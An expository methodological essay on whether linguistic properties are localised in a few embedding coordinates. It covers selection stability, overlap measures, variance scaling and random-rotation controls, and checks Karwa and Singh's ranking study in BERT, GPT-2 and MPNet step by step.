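*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) interprets similar figures more favourably. It selected hallucination neurons in five models and six domains, including law, finance and computer code. Across 60 experiments with five random seeds each, the overlap averaged 0.467 and ranged from 0.351 to 0.640. All 60 would fall below the 0.7 threshold, but the paper takes this moderate agreement as confirmation of a genuine signal. Both interpretations can be right, because an overlap far above chance but far below 1 is evidence both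 that there is a signal and that the probe could have used other neurons.

The fifth diagnostic gave mixed results. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. The paper calculates a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that the single shared neuron arose by chance, but this assumes that all 348,160 neurons are equally likely to be selected. If the probe effectively chose from only 100 neurons with large values, random sets of ten and four neurons would share at least one about 35% of the time.

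A probe can transfer even without shared neurons. The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so different neurons must carry some of the same information. However, Vaddi and Vaddi found that the average AUC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 in other domains.

### Keeping only the coordinates that recur

Researchers often handle instability by repeating the selection on many samples and keeping only the coordinates that appear in most of them, as in stability selection. With an L1 penalty, this can discard good coordinates. Suppose two coordinates carry the same signal and a probe picks each one half the time. If the runs were independent, the BERT study's rule of at least 12 runs out of 15 would keep a given coordinate only about 2% of the time, so the researcher would usually lose both coordinates and their signal.

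An elastic net reduces this problem because it tends to keep both members of a pair. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) combined elastic-net regularisation with stability selection to find neurons associated with errors in particular parts of a citation, such as the author or title. It reports that suppressing these neurons improved accuracy, while ablating random neurons did not.

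Another option is to group strongly correlated coordinates first and measure how much the selected groups overlap across runs. In the example with ten pairs, every run selects one coordinate from each pair, so the overlap would rise from about 0.33 to 1. The researcher could then say that the ten groups are stable without claiming that either coordinate in a pair is special.

### When different rankings agree

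One can also compare selections across ranking methods. If several methods with different assumptions select the same coordinates, the selection is less likely to be an artifact of one method. Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three language models and reported that the best ones shared over 60% of their top neurons.

That figure describes only the most similar pairs. In the first layer of BERT, on part-of-speech tagging, difference of means shared 66% of its top neurons with an elastic-net probe and 55% with an L1 probe. The elastic-net and L1 probes, which are closely related methods, shared up to 64%. An L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method, so the re-examination's 50% threshold would also flag ordinary part-of-speech neurons in BERT. Greedy Gaussian selection shared few neurons with any other method.

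Some of the percentages may be Jaccard overlaps rather than simple shares. Fan and colleagues define the pairwise figure as an intersection and report less than 3% for random rankings. But two random sets of 10, 30 or 50 neurons out of 768 would share 3.9% of their neurons, averaged over the three sizes, while their Jaccard overlap would average about 2%. If the figures are Jaccard overlaps, 66% would mean that the two sets share about 80% of their neurons.

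Agreement was also lower in BERT's last layer for some methods. The paper scores each ranking by its overlap with a combined ranking from all the methods. Between layers 6 and 12, the elastic net's score fell from 0.544 to 0.391, while the score for difference of means fell only from 0.550 to 0.515. Fan and colleagues attribute the last layer's difficulty to strong correlations between its neurons.

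Their accuracy results show why agreement isn't the same as quality. These come from BERT on part-of-speech tagging, with a new probe trained on the top 30 neurons to distinguish one tag from the rest:

| Ranking | L2 probe | L1 probe | Difference of means | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with 30 neurons | 95% | 93% | 92% | 81% |

The L2 probe's neurons overlapped least with those of the other two but gave the highest accuracy. Sets that overlap little can all perform far better than random and differ from each other by only a few points of accuracy.

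Differences in set size can also distort comparisons of overlap. In the BERT detection study, the coordinates selected by L1 had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.05 to 0.19 with those that separated the two classes well on their own. For four of the six text generators, the second set was 4 to 13 times as large as the first, so the overlap could have been at most about 0.08 to 0.25, even if the larger set had contained all of the smaller one. For GPT-2, the two sets were almost equal in size, so an overlap of at most 0.19 means they shared less than a third of their coordinates.

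### Coordinates with very large variance

Methods can agree simply because they all rank coordinates with large values highly. Suppose a five-carrier vector also includes a coordinate that carries no information about tense but has a standard deviation of 50. With 100 sentences in each tense, sampling noise gives this coordinate a gap between the tense means with a standard deviation of 50 × 0.1414, or 7.1. The carriers have gaps of about 1.5. Ranking by difference of means would put the noisy coordinate above the typical carrier about 83% of the time, and in the top 30 about 97% of the time.

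An L1 probe trained on the same values would have the same problem, because the coordinate with the largest gap is the first to get a non-zero weight. The two methods would agree, and the selection would recur in bootstrap samples. The same coordinate would probably also appear in rankings for negation and sentence length, so high overlap would be a result of scale.

Coordinates like this exist in real models. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues described "outlier dimensions", and Timkey and van Schijndel described "rogue dimensions". *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* cites both papers as evidence that single coordinates in BERT can carry meaningful signals, so deleting every high-variance coordinate could remove useful information.

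A better first step is to standardise each coordinate using only the training data. In the example, the useless coordinate's chance gap then shrinks to about 0.14, while the carriers' gaps are about 1.2. The BERT study did this for all 9,216 of its coordinates. Neither *H-Neurons* nor its re-examination describes such a step, so the selection may have favoured neurons that typically make large contributions.

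Standardising works badly when a coordinate's large variance comes from a few extreme values. If a coordinate normally has a standard deviation of 1 but jumps to 1,000 in one sentence out of 1,000, its standard deviation rises to about 32. Dividing by 32 shrinks its ordinary variation so much that an L1 probe may give the coordinate zero weight. Dividing by the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, avoids this. Standardising can also inflate a nearly constant coordinate whose tiny variations are mostly rounding error. Repeating the ranking without the few highest-variance coordinates shows whether the rest of the selection changes.

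### A single direction is always enough

A linear probe for two classes turns each vector into a single number, a weighted sum of however many coordinates it uses. If the researcher rotated the axes so that the first one pointed along the probe's weights, that coordinate alone would give the probe's full accuracy. This holds for every two-class property that a linear probe can detect, so finding that tense occupies one dimension doesn't show whether tense is localised. For a property with m classes, a linear probe needs at most m − 1 directions.

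Whether a few coordinates carry tense therefore depends on the axes in which the model happens to store its vectors. In the even-spread model, every coordinate has a δ of 0.3. Rotating the axes so that the first points equally along all 768 original coordinates raises its δ to 0.3 × √768, or about 8.3, and reduces the others' to zero. The rotation preserves the information in the vectors but puts all the information about tense in one coordinate.

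To test whether the original axes matter, a researcher can repeat the whole restriction test in randomly rotated ones:

1. Standardise the original coordinates.
2. Generate a random rotation, for example by filling a 768-by-768 matrix with normally distributed random numbers and making its columns perpendicular and of length 1.
3. Multiply every vector by this matrix, in both the training and test data.
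4. Rank the new coordinates, retrain probes on the top k and plot accuracy against k.
5. Repeat with other random rotations to see how much the curve varies.

The coordinates have to be standardised before a random rotation. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 50 and the other 767 have a standard deviation of 1, the rotation spreads the large one over every new axis, where it would account for about three-quarters of the variance. Accuracy with all the coordinates should stay nearly the same after rotation. An L2 probe is the better choice for scoring because rotation changes an L1 penalty but not an L2 penalty.

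The toy models show what the control can reveal, assuming that the ranking is perfect:

| Model | Original axes, top 5 | Original axes, top 30 | Rotated axes, top 5 | Rotated axes, top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five carriers | 95% | 95% | about 66% | about 79% |
| Even spread | 75% | 95% | about 98% | almost 100% |

When five coordinates carry the signal, rotation spreads it across the new axes and the top coordinates do much worse, which supports a claim about the original axes. In the even-spread model, rotation makes the top coordinates do better, because some of the new axes lie closer to the tense direction by chance. Tense could therefore be less concentrated in the original axes than in randomly chosen ones, even if the top 30 coordinates retain 95% accuracy. The random-set control can't detect this because it compares only sets of the original coordinates.

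### Why a model's own axes might be special

In some parts of a model, the architecture gives each coordinate a separate role. For example, a feedforward layer applies a function to each neuron's value separately. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so it turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). If (3, −2) is first rotated by a quarter turn to (2, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −2) rather than (3, 0). Because the result depends on the axes, researchers say these neurons have a privileged basis.

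The argument is weaker for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. Layers process this vector mainly through matrix multiplication, so one could rotate it, adjust the matrices to match and get almost the same model. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* notes this distinction and uses coordinates from the residual stream, while the hallucination studies use feedforward neurons. Sentence embeddings usually come from the residual stream too. The residual stream's axes may still be special to some degree, because layer normalisation scales each coordinate separately and common training algorithms such as Adam scale each weight's update separately. The rotation control can test whether this matters for a given property.

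Sparse autoencoders, which learn their own axes, have a similar problem with uniqueness. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reviews work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that training on the same data with different random seeds produced substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues later found that the unstable features fall into small subspaces that recur between runs, which suggests that much of the instability comes from different choices of axes within the same space. Comparing only individual features would miss these shared subspaces.

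## A published experiment checked step by step

The sentence pair about the river comes from a study that Karwa and Singh presented at the 2025 Workshop on Trustworthy NLP. They ranked the coordinates of three language models' embeddings for nine linguistic properties, trained probes on the top few, and concluded that most of the properties are concentrated in a small number of coordinates. Their appendices give enough figures to run many of the checks described so far without new experiments.

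### The sentence pairs

The dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs for each property. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, a description of the property and some example pairs, then had it write new pairs in batches of 100. They checked a sample by hand and report that over 99% of those pairs differed only minimally and were in the right order, such as present tense first. They also included a control "property" whose pairs are unrelated sentences, such as "They sound excited" and "The farmer has 20 sheep".

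The experiment used embeddings from BERT, GPT-2 (an older model that reads text only from left to right) and MPNet (a model similar to BERT). The probe, a logistic regression, receives one sentence's embedding and predicts whether that sentence came first or second in its pair. For tense, this means telling the present from the past. Chance accuracy is 50%.

A probe should do no better than chance on synonyms, because "The music was calming" could just as well come after "The music was soothing" as before it. But a probe on all of BERT's coordinates scored 74%. The accuracies in the appendices are all multiples of 1/400, which suggests 400 test sentences, or 20% of the 2,000 for each property. The standard error of a guessing probe would then be 2.5 points, so 74% is almost ten standard errors above chance. These pairs therefore contain an unintended cue to their order, perhaps because Gemini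 tended to write the more common word first. The pairs for other properties might contain such a cue too.

### The Embedding Dimension Importance score

Karwa and Singh rank coordinates by a weighted sum of three statistics:

EDI = 0.6 × W + 0.2 × M + 0.2 × R

W is −log p from the signed-rank test, and M is mutual information. R is the absolute weight in a logistic regression after recursive feature elimination, or zero if the elimination discards the coordinate. The researchers rescale each statistic to run from 0 to 1. A coordinate with W = 0.9, M = 0.7 and R = 0.5 then scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.78.

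They gave the signed-rank test the largest weight because they found in their own testing that it strongly predicted importance, but they don't describe that testing. If it used the same evaluations as the final results, those results would favour the score slightly.

The rescaling makes scores hard to compare between properties. The signed-rank test found no significant coordinates for synonyms, but the top synonym coordinate has an EDI score of 0.875. M and R can contribute at most 0.4, so its W must be at least 0.79. This is possible only if the researchers rescaled each property separately, which gives the best coordinate a high W even when it is barely better than the rest. A high score means that a coordinate ranks well among the 768 for that property, but it is a poor measure of how clearly the embedding encodes the property.

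Coordinate 180 has the only perfect score, 1.0, for definiteness (the difference between "the" and "a"). The researchers say this is expected, since most English sentences contain articles. But the probe needed 25 coordinates to approach its full accuracy on definiteness, and only four for factuality, where the highest score was 0.974.

The paper also uses 0.8 as a threshold for relevance. Eliminated coordinates have R = 0, so the number of coordinates above the threshold can't exceed the number that survive elimination. The text gives the number of survivors as 20, but the figure captions give it as 25. For polarity, the paper reports more than 20 coordinates above 0.8, which would be impossible if only 20 had survived.

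### Three evaluations

The baseline is the accuracy of a probe trained on all 768 coordinates. The researchers then ran three evaluations, training a new probe each time:

1. Add coordinates from the top of the ranking, one at a time, until test accuracy reaches 95% of the baseline.
2. Use only the 100 lowest-ranked coordinates.
3. Use the top 25 coordinates for each of the other properties, including the control.

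These are the results for BERT. The last column gives the highest score in the third evaluation and the property that supplied the coordinates.

| Property | All 768 | Coordinates needed | Lowest 100 | Best other property's 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 99.75% | 4 | 59.75% | 96.50% (tense) |
| Polarity | 97.75% | 8 | 55.75% | 89.50% (negation) |
| Quantity | 100% | 9 | 64.25% | 90.25% (intensifier) |
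| Negation | 99.25% | 11 | 58.00% | 91.00% (tense) |
| Tense | 99.75% | 11 | 46.25% | 91.50% (control) |
| Intensifier | 99.25% | 19 | 51.50% | 85.50% (quantity) |
| Definiteness | 94.50% | 25 | 54.25% | 84.25% (intensifier) |
| Voice | 100% | 30 | 52.00% | 84.00% (definiteness) |
| Synonym | 74.00% | 392 | 46.25% | 61.75% (quantity) |
| Control | 52.00% | 1 | 45.75% | 53.25% (voice) |

The strongest case for localisation starts with five of the nine properties, for which 11 coordinates or fewer, under 1.5% of the vector, reach 95% of the full accuracy. The 100 lowest-ranked coordinates do far worse, although there are many more of them. Coordinates ranked for other properties usually do worse too, and those that do best sometimes come from a related property, as when negation coordinates predict polarity. The method also gives low EDI scores and near-chance accuracy on unrelated control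 pairs, as it should. The researchers conclude that the information needed to classify each property is concentrated in a small subset of coordinates, and that the EDI score identifies coordinates specific to that property.

### Tense from the control coordinates

The tense row fits this conclusion least well. Apart from tense's own coordinates, the ones that scored highest on tense came from the control, which has no property to find. They got 366 of 400 answers right (91.50%), compared with 399 for the full vector. Retained accuracy is 366/399, or 92%. Chance-corrected retention is (366 − 200)/(399 − 200), or 83%.

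These coordinates are close to a random selection. The signed-rank test gave every coordinate the same p-value on the control pairs, so W probably contributed nothing, and the ranking depended on chance differences in mutual information and probe weights. None of the top ten control coordinates is in the top ten for tense.

The result is the best of nine scores, so a typical set would score lower. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of five points, for example, their average would be about seven points below the best, or 84%. For most properties, the paper gives only the best score. Even so, a set chosen from noise scored higher than all eight sets chosen for real properties.

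Eleven tense coordinates scored at least 95%, better than the 91.5% scored by 25 control coordinates. The even-spread model gives a rough comparison at equal size. If 25 equally good, independent coordinates score 91.5%, each has a δ of 0.27, so 11 would score 82% and 36 would reach 95%. By this estimate, the ranking reduces the number of coordinates needed for tense from 36 or more to 11. That reduction doesn't suggest that tense is absent from the rest of the vector.

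### Comparisons at different sizes

The study includes no random sets for comparison, and the sets it does compare differ in size. Excluding synonyms and the control, a property's own set has 4 to 30 coordinates. The sets from other properties have 25, and the lowest-ranked set has 100.

For six of the nine properties, this makes the result more convincing, because the property's own coordinates beat the best of the other sets with no more than 25 coordinates. Factuality is an exception. Its own top four coordinates reached the 94.8% target, but 25 tense coordinates scored 96.5%. The procedure stopped at four, so it isn't clear how 25 factuality coordinates would have done.

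The comparison with the lowest-ranked coordinates is weaker evidence, as it was in the earlier studies that relied on it. Some of those coordinates are also informative. The paper calls 59.75% on factuality "approximately random", but on 400 sentences that is almost four standard errors above chance. The 64.25% on quantity is nearly six standard errors above chance.

The results across properties don't clearly support the idea that related properties share coordinates either. Among the sets chosen for other properties, the negation coordinates worked best for polarity, which fits that idea. But the tense coordinates, rather than the polarity coordinates, worked best for negation, and they also worked best for factuality.

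### The stopping rule

The first evaluation stops adding coordinates based on test accuracy, so the test data help to choose k. For tense, the target is 95% of 399, so the procedure stops at the first set with at least 380 correct answers. The standard error at that accuracy is about four answers. Because the procedure checks accuracy after adding each coordinate, it tends to stop at a set that scored slightly high by chance, so its values of k are probably a little too small.

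This matters more when accuracy rises slowly. On synonyms, the full probe got 296 answers right, so the target was 282, which is 14 fewer. The standard error is about nine answers, so another test set could easily have given a much smaller or larger number than 392 coordinates.

The rule does not work at all for the control. The control's baseline is 52%, and 95% of that is 49.4%, slightly below chance. Random guessing would usually meet that target, so it is unsurprising that one coordinate did. The researchers acknowledge that the low baseline explains this result. Other properties with weak baselines, such as synonyms, have the same problem to a lesser degree.

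The main text also reports accuracies for the top-ranked sets, but they seem to come from a different run. They are multiples of 1/300 instead of 1/400, and some fall below the target. For example, BERT's top tense coordinates score 94.0% in the main text, but the rule in the appendix would require 94.8%.

### Scores well below chance

Across the three models, 13 of the 30 scores for the lowest-ranked coordinates are below chance (50%), and six are at least three standard errors below. The lowest is 35.75%, for synonyms in GPT-2. If the 400 test sentences are independent, this is 5.7 standard errors below chance. Even if the probe always got both sentences of a pair right or both wrong, leaving only 200 independent results, the score would be four standard errors below chance.

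A probe that has learned nothing should score about 50%, so something in the procedure is probably making it learn the wrong answers. The paper describes an 80–20 split for a separate classifier, which identifies the property from the difference between two embeddings. It doesn't state the split for these evaluations, whether pairs stayed together, or which sentences the researchers used for the ranking, so any explanation is an inference.

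One possibility is that they split the near-identical pairs between the training and test sets, which can push accuracy below chance. Two recent studies made this mistake and corrected it:

- *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used examples stored as pairs with opposite labels. At one layer, the probe's accuracy was 24.4% with a random split and 56% when both members of a pair stayed on the same side.
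- In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a probe predicted whether people had preferred a reply to its alternative. With 74% of test replies having their partner in the training set, the probe scored 21.75%. It scored above chance once the data were split by pair.

In MPNet, the lowest-ranked coordinates scored only 41.25% on the control, which is 3.5 standard errors below chance. Split pairs wouldn't easily explain that score, though, because the two sentences in each control pair are unrelated.

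Ranking the coordinates on all the data, including the test sentences, could explain both. The lowest-ranked coordinates have almost no average difference between first and second sentences. If a coordinate's difference is zero over all the data and happens to be +0.08 on the test sentences, it must be −0.02 on the training sentences, which are four times as numerous. The probe learns the negative difference and gets the test sentences wrong. The brain-imaging blog post *classification based hypothesis testing* (2016) describes this effect and notes that it is strongest when the two classes are very similar. A mailing-list discussion, *below-chance classification performance*, reports below-chance results after a researcher deliberately chose the least informative voxels.

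The effect can be large. Suppose all 768 coordinates are independent noise, with 1,000 sentences in each class. A researcher picks the 100 coordinates with the smallest differences between classes, measured on all the data, then trains a probe on 80% of the sentences and tests it on the rest. The probe would score only about 33%. Real coordinates are correlated, which should weaken the effect. For them, scores between 35% and 45% are plausible.

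If the researchers did rank the coordinates on all the data, the top-ranked ones would also have gained an advantage. In the earlier noise example, which had as many sentences, that advantage was only about eight points, far too little to explain scores of 95%. But below-chance scores exaggerate the gap between the top and bottom of the ranking, so the bottom-100 results are not reliable evidence that those coordinates lack information.

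### One coordinate in GPT-2

The GPT-2 results look like even stronger evidence of localisation, since a single coordinate was enough for three properties. But other properties' coordinates did almost as well:

| Property | Example of the change | All coordinates | Coordinates needed | Best other property's 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definiteness | the → a | 95.75% | 1 | 94.00% (intensifier) |
| Factuality | is → could be | 100% | 1 | 99.75% (negation) |
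| Voice | won → was won by | 100% | 1 | 99.00% (intensifier) |
| Intensifier | easy → surprisingly easy | 100% | 4 | 96.00% (definiteness) |
| Negation | is → is not | 98.50% | 6 | 94.75% (intensifier) |
| Quantity | two → several | 99.75% | 8 | 93.00% (polarity) |
| Synonym | calming → soothing | 63.00% | 26 | 53.50% (intensifier) |
| Polarity | passed → failed | 99.75% | 28 | 83.00% (quantity) |
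| Tense | flows → flowed | 99.50% | 76 | 75.25% (definiteness) |

For the first five properties, the best set of coordinates ranked for another property meets the 95% target. For definiteness, coordinates ranked for factuality and synonyms also meet it. These results don't fit the researchers' conclusion that the score finds coordinates specific to each property.

A simpler explanation may be that GPT-2's embeddings contain a few coordinates that respond strongly to sentence length and to the first word. In the examples, four of the first five properties usually change the number of words in the sentence, and the fifth, definiteness, often changes the first word. The last four properties usually change neither, and they need more coordinates.

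Averaging over tokens could produce such coordinates. Suppose a coordinate has a value of 300 for the first token and zero for all the others. Its average is 60 in a sentence of five tokens and 43 in one of seven, so the sentence's length can be calculated from the average. If the value for the first token also depends on which word it is, the average could separate "The bird flew away" from "A bird flew away". This explanation is speculative, and the pattern doesn't appear in the other two models. In BERT, voice needed 30 coordinates and polarity only eight. MPNet needed 263 for voice and 347 for intensifiers, but only one for definiteness.

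### The four claims and the missing runs

The study supports the claim that a few coordinates suffice. In BERT, 30 or fewer are enough for eight of the nine properties to reach 95% of the baseline, and neither the stopping rule nor a leak in the ranking is likely to change this much. However, the test only measures how well the coordinates distinguish first sentences from second ones in this dataset, which may partly depend on length or on habits in Gemini's writing. The claim is also less general across models, since tense needs 76 coordinates in GPT-2 and two properties need hundreds in MPNet.

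The claim that the selected coordinates are better than others has partial support. In BERT, for six properties, the set selected for the property outperformed the best of nine alternative sets without using more coordinates. None of the alternatives was random, though. Takeshita and colleagues found that removing a random half of an embedding's coordinates has little effect, so random sets could perform better than the 100 lowest-ranked coordinates.

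The researchers did not test whether the remaining coordinates lack the information. The tense result is evidence that those coordinates do contain it, because the 25 control coordinates probably include few or none of the 11 that sufficed for tense. The researchers also did not test whether the models use the selected coordinates. They suggest replacing each high-scoring coordinate with its mean as future work, and say that using the method to reduce bias would need more experiments.

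Six further runs would settle most of these questions:

1. Repeat the first evaluation with whole pairs assigned to training, validation or test data, so that ranking, choosing k and scoring never share a sentence.
2. Retrain probes on random sets of the same size as each selected set. Nine properties in three models make 27 comparisons, so at least 539 random sets would be necessary for a Bonferroni-corrected p-value to reach 0.05.
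3. Compare each property's own top k with the top k for every other property, at several values of k, and report all the scores.
4. Remove the top 11, 25, 50 and 100 coordinates, and so on, and retrain a probe on the rest each time.
5. Train a classifier on only the sentence's length and first word, and repeat the main test on pairs that match in both.
6. Shift the selected coordinates of each token in BERT's last layer towards the other tense's mean, and see whether the predicted verbs change tense without changing lemma. Do the same with random coordinates matched for variance.

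The last run has to change the token vectors because the averaged sentence embedding is computed after the model has finished, so editing it can't affect the output. The other five runs need only the saved embeddings, the original sentences and many small logistic regressions.
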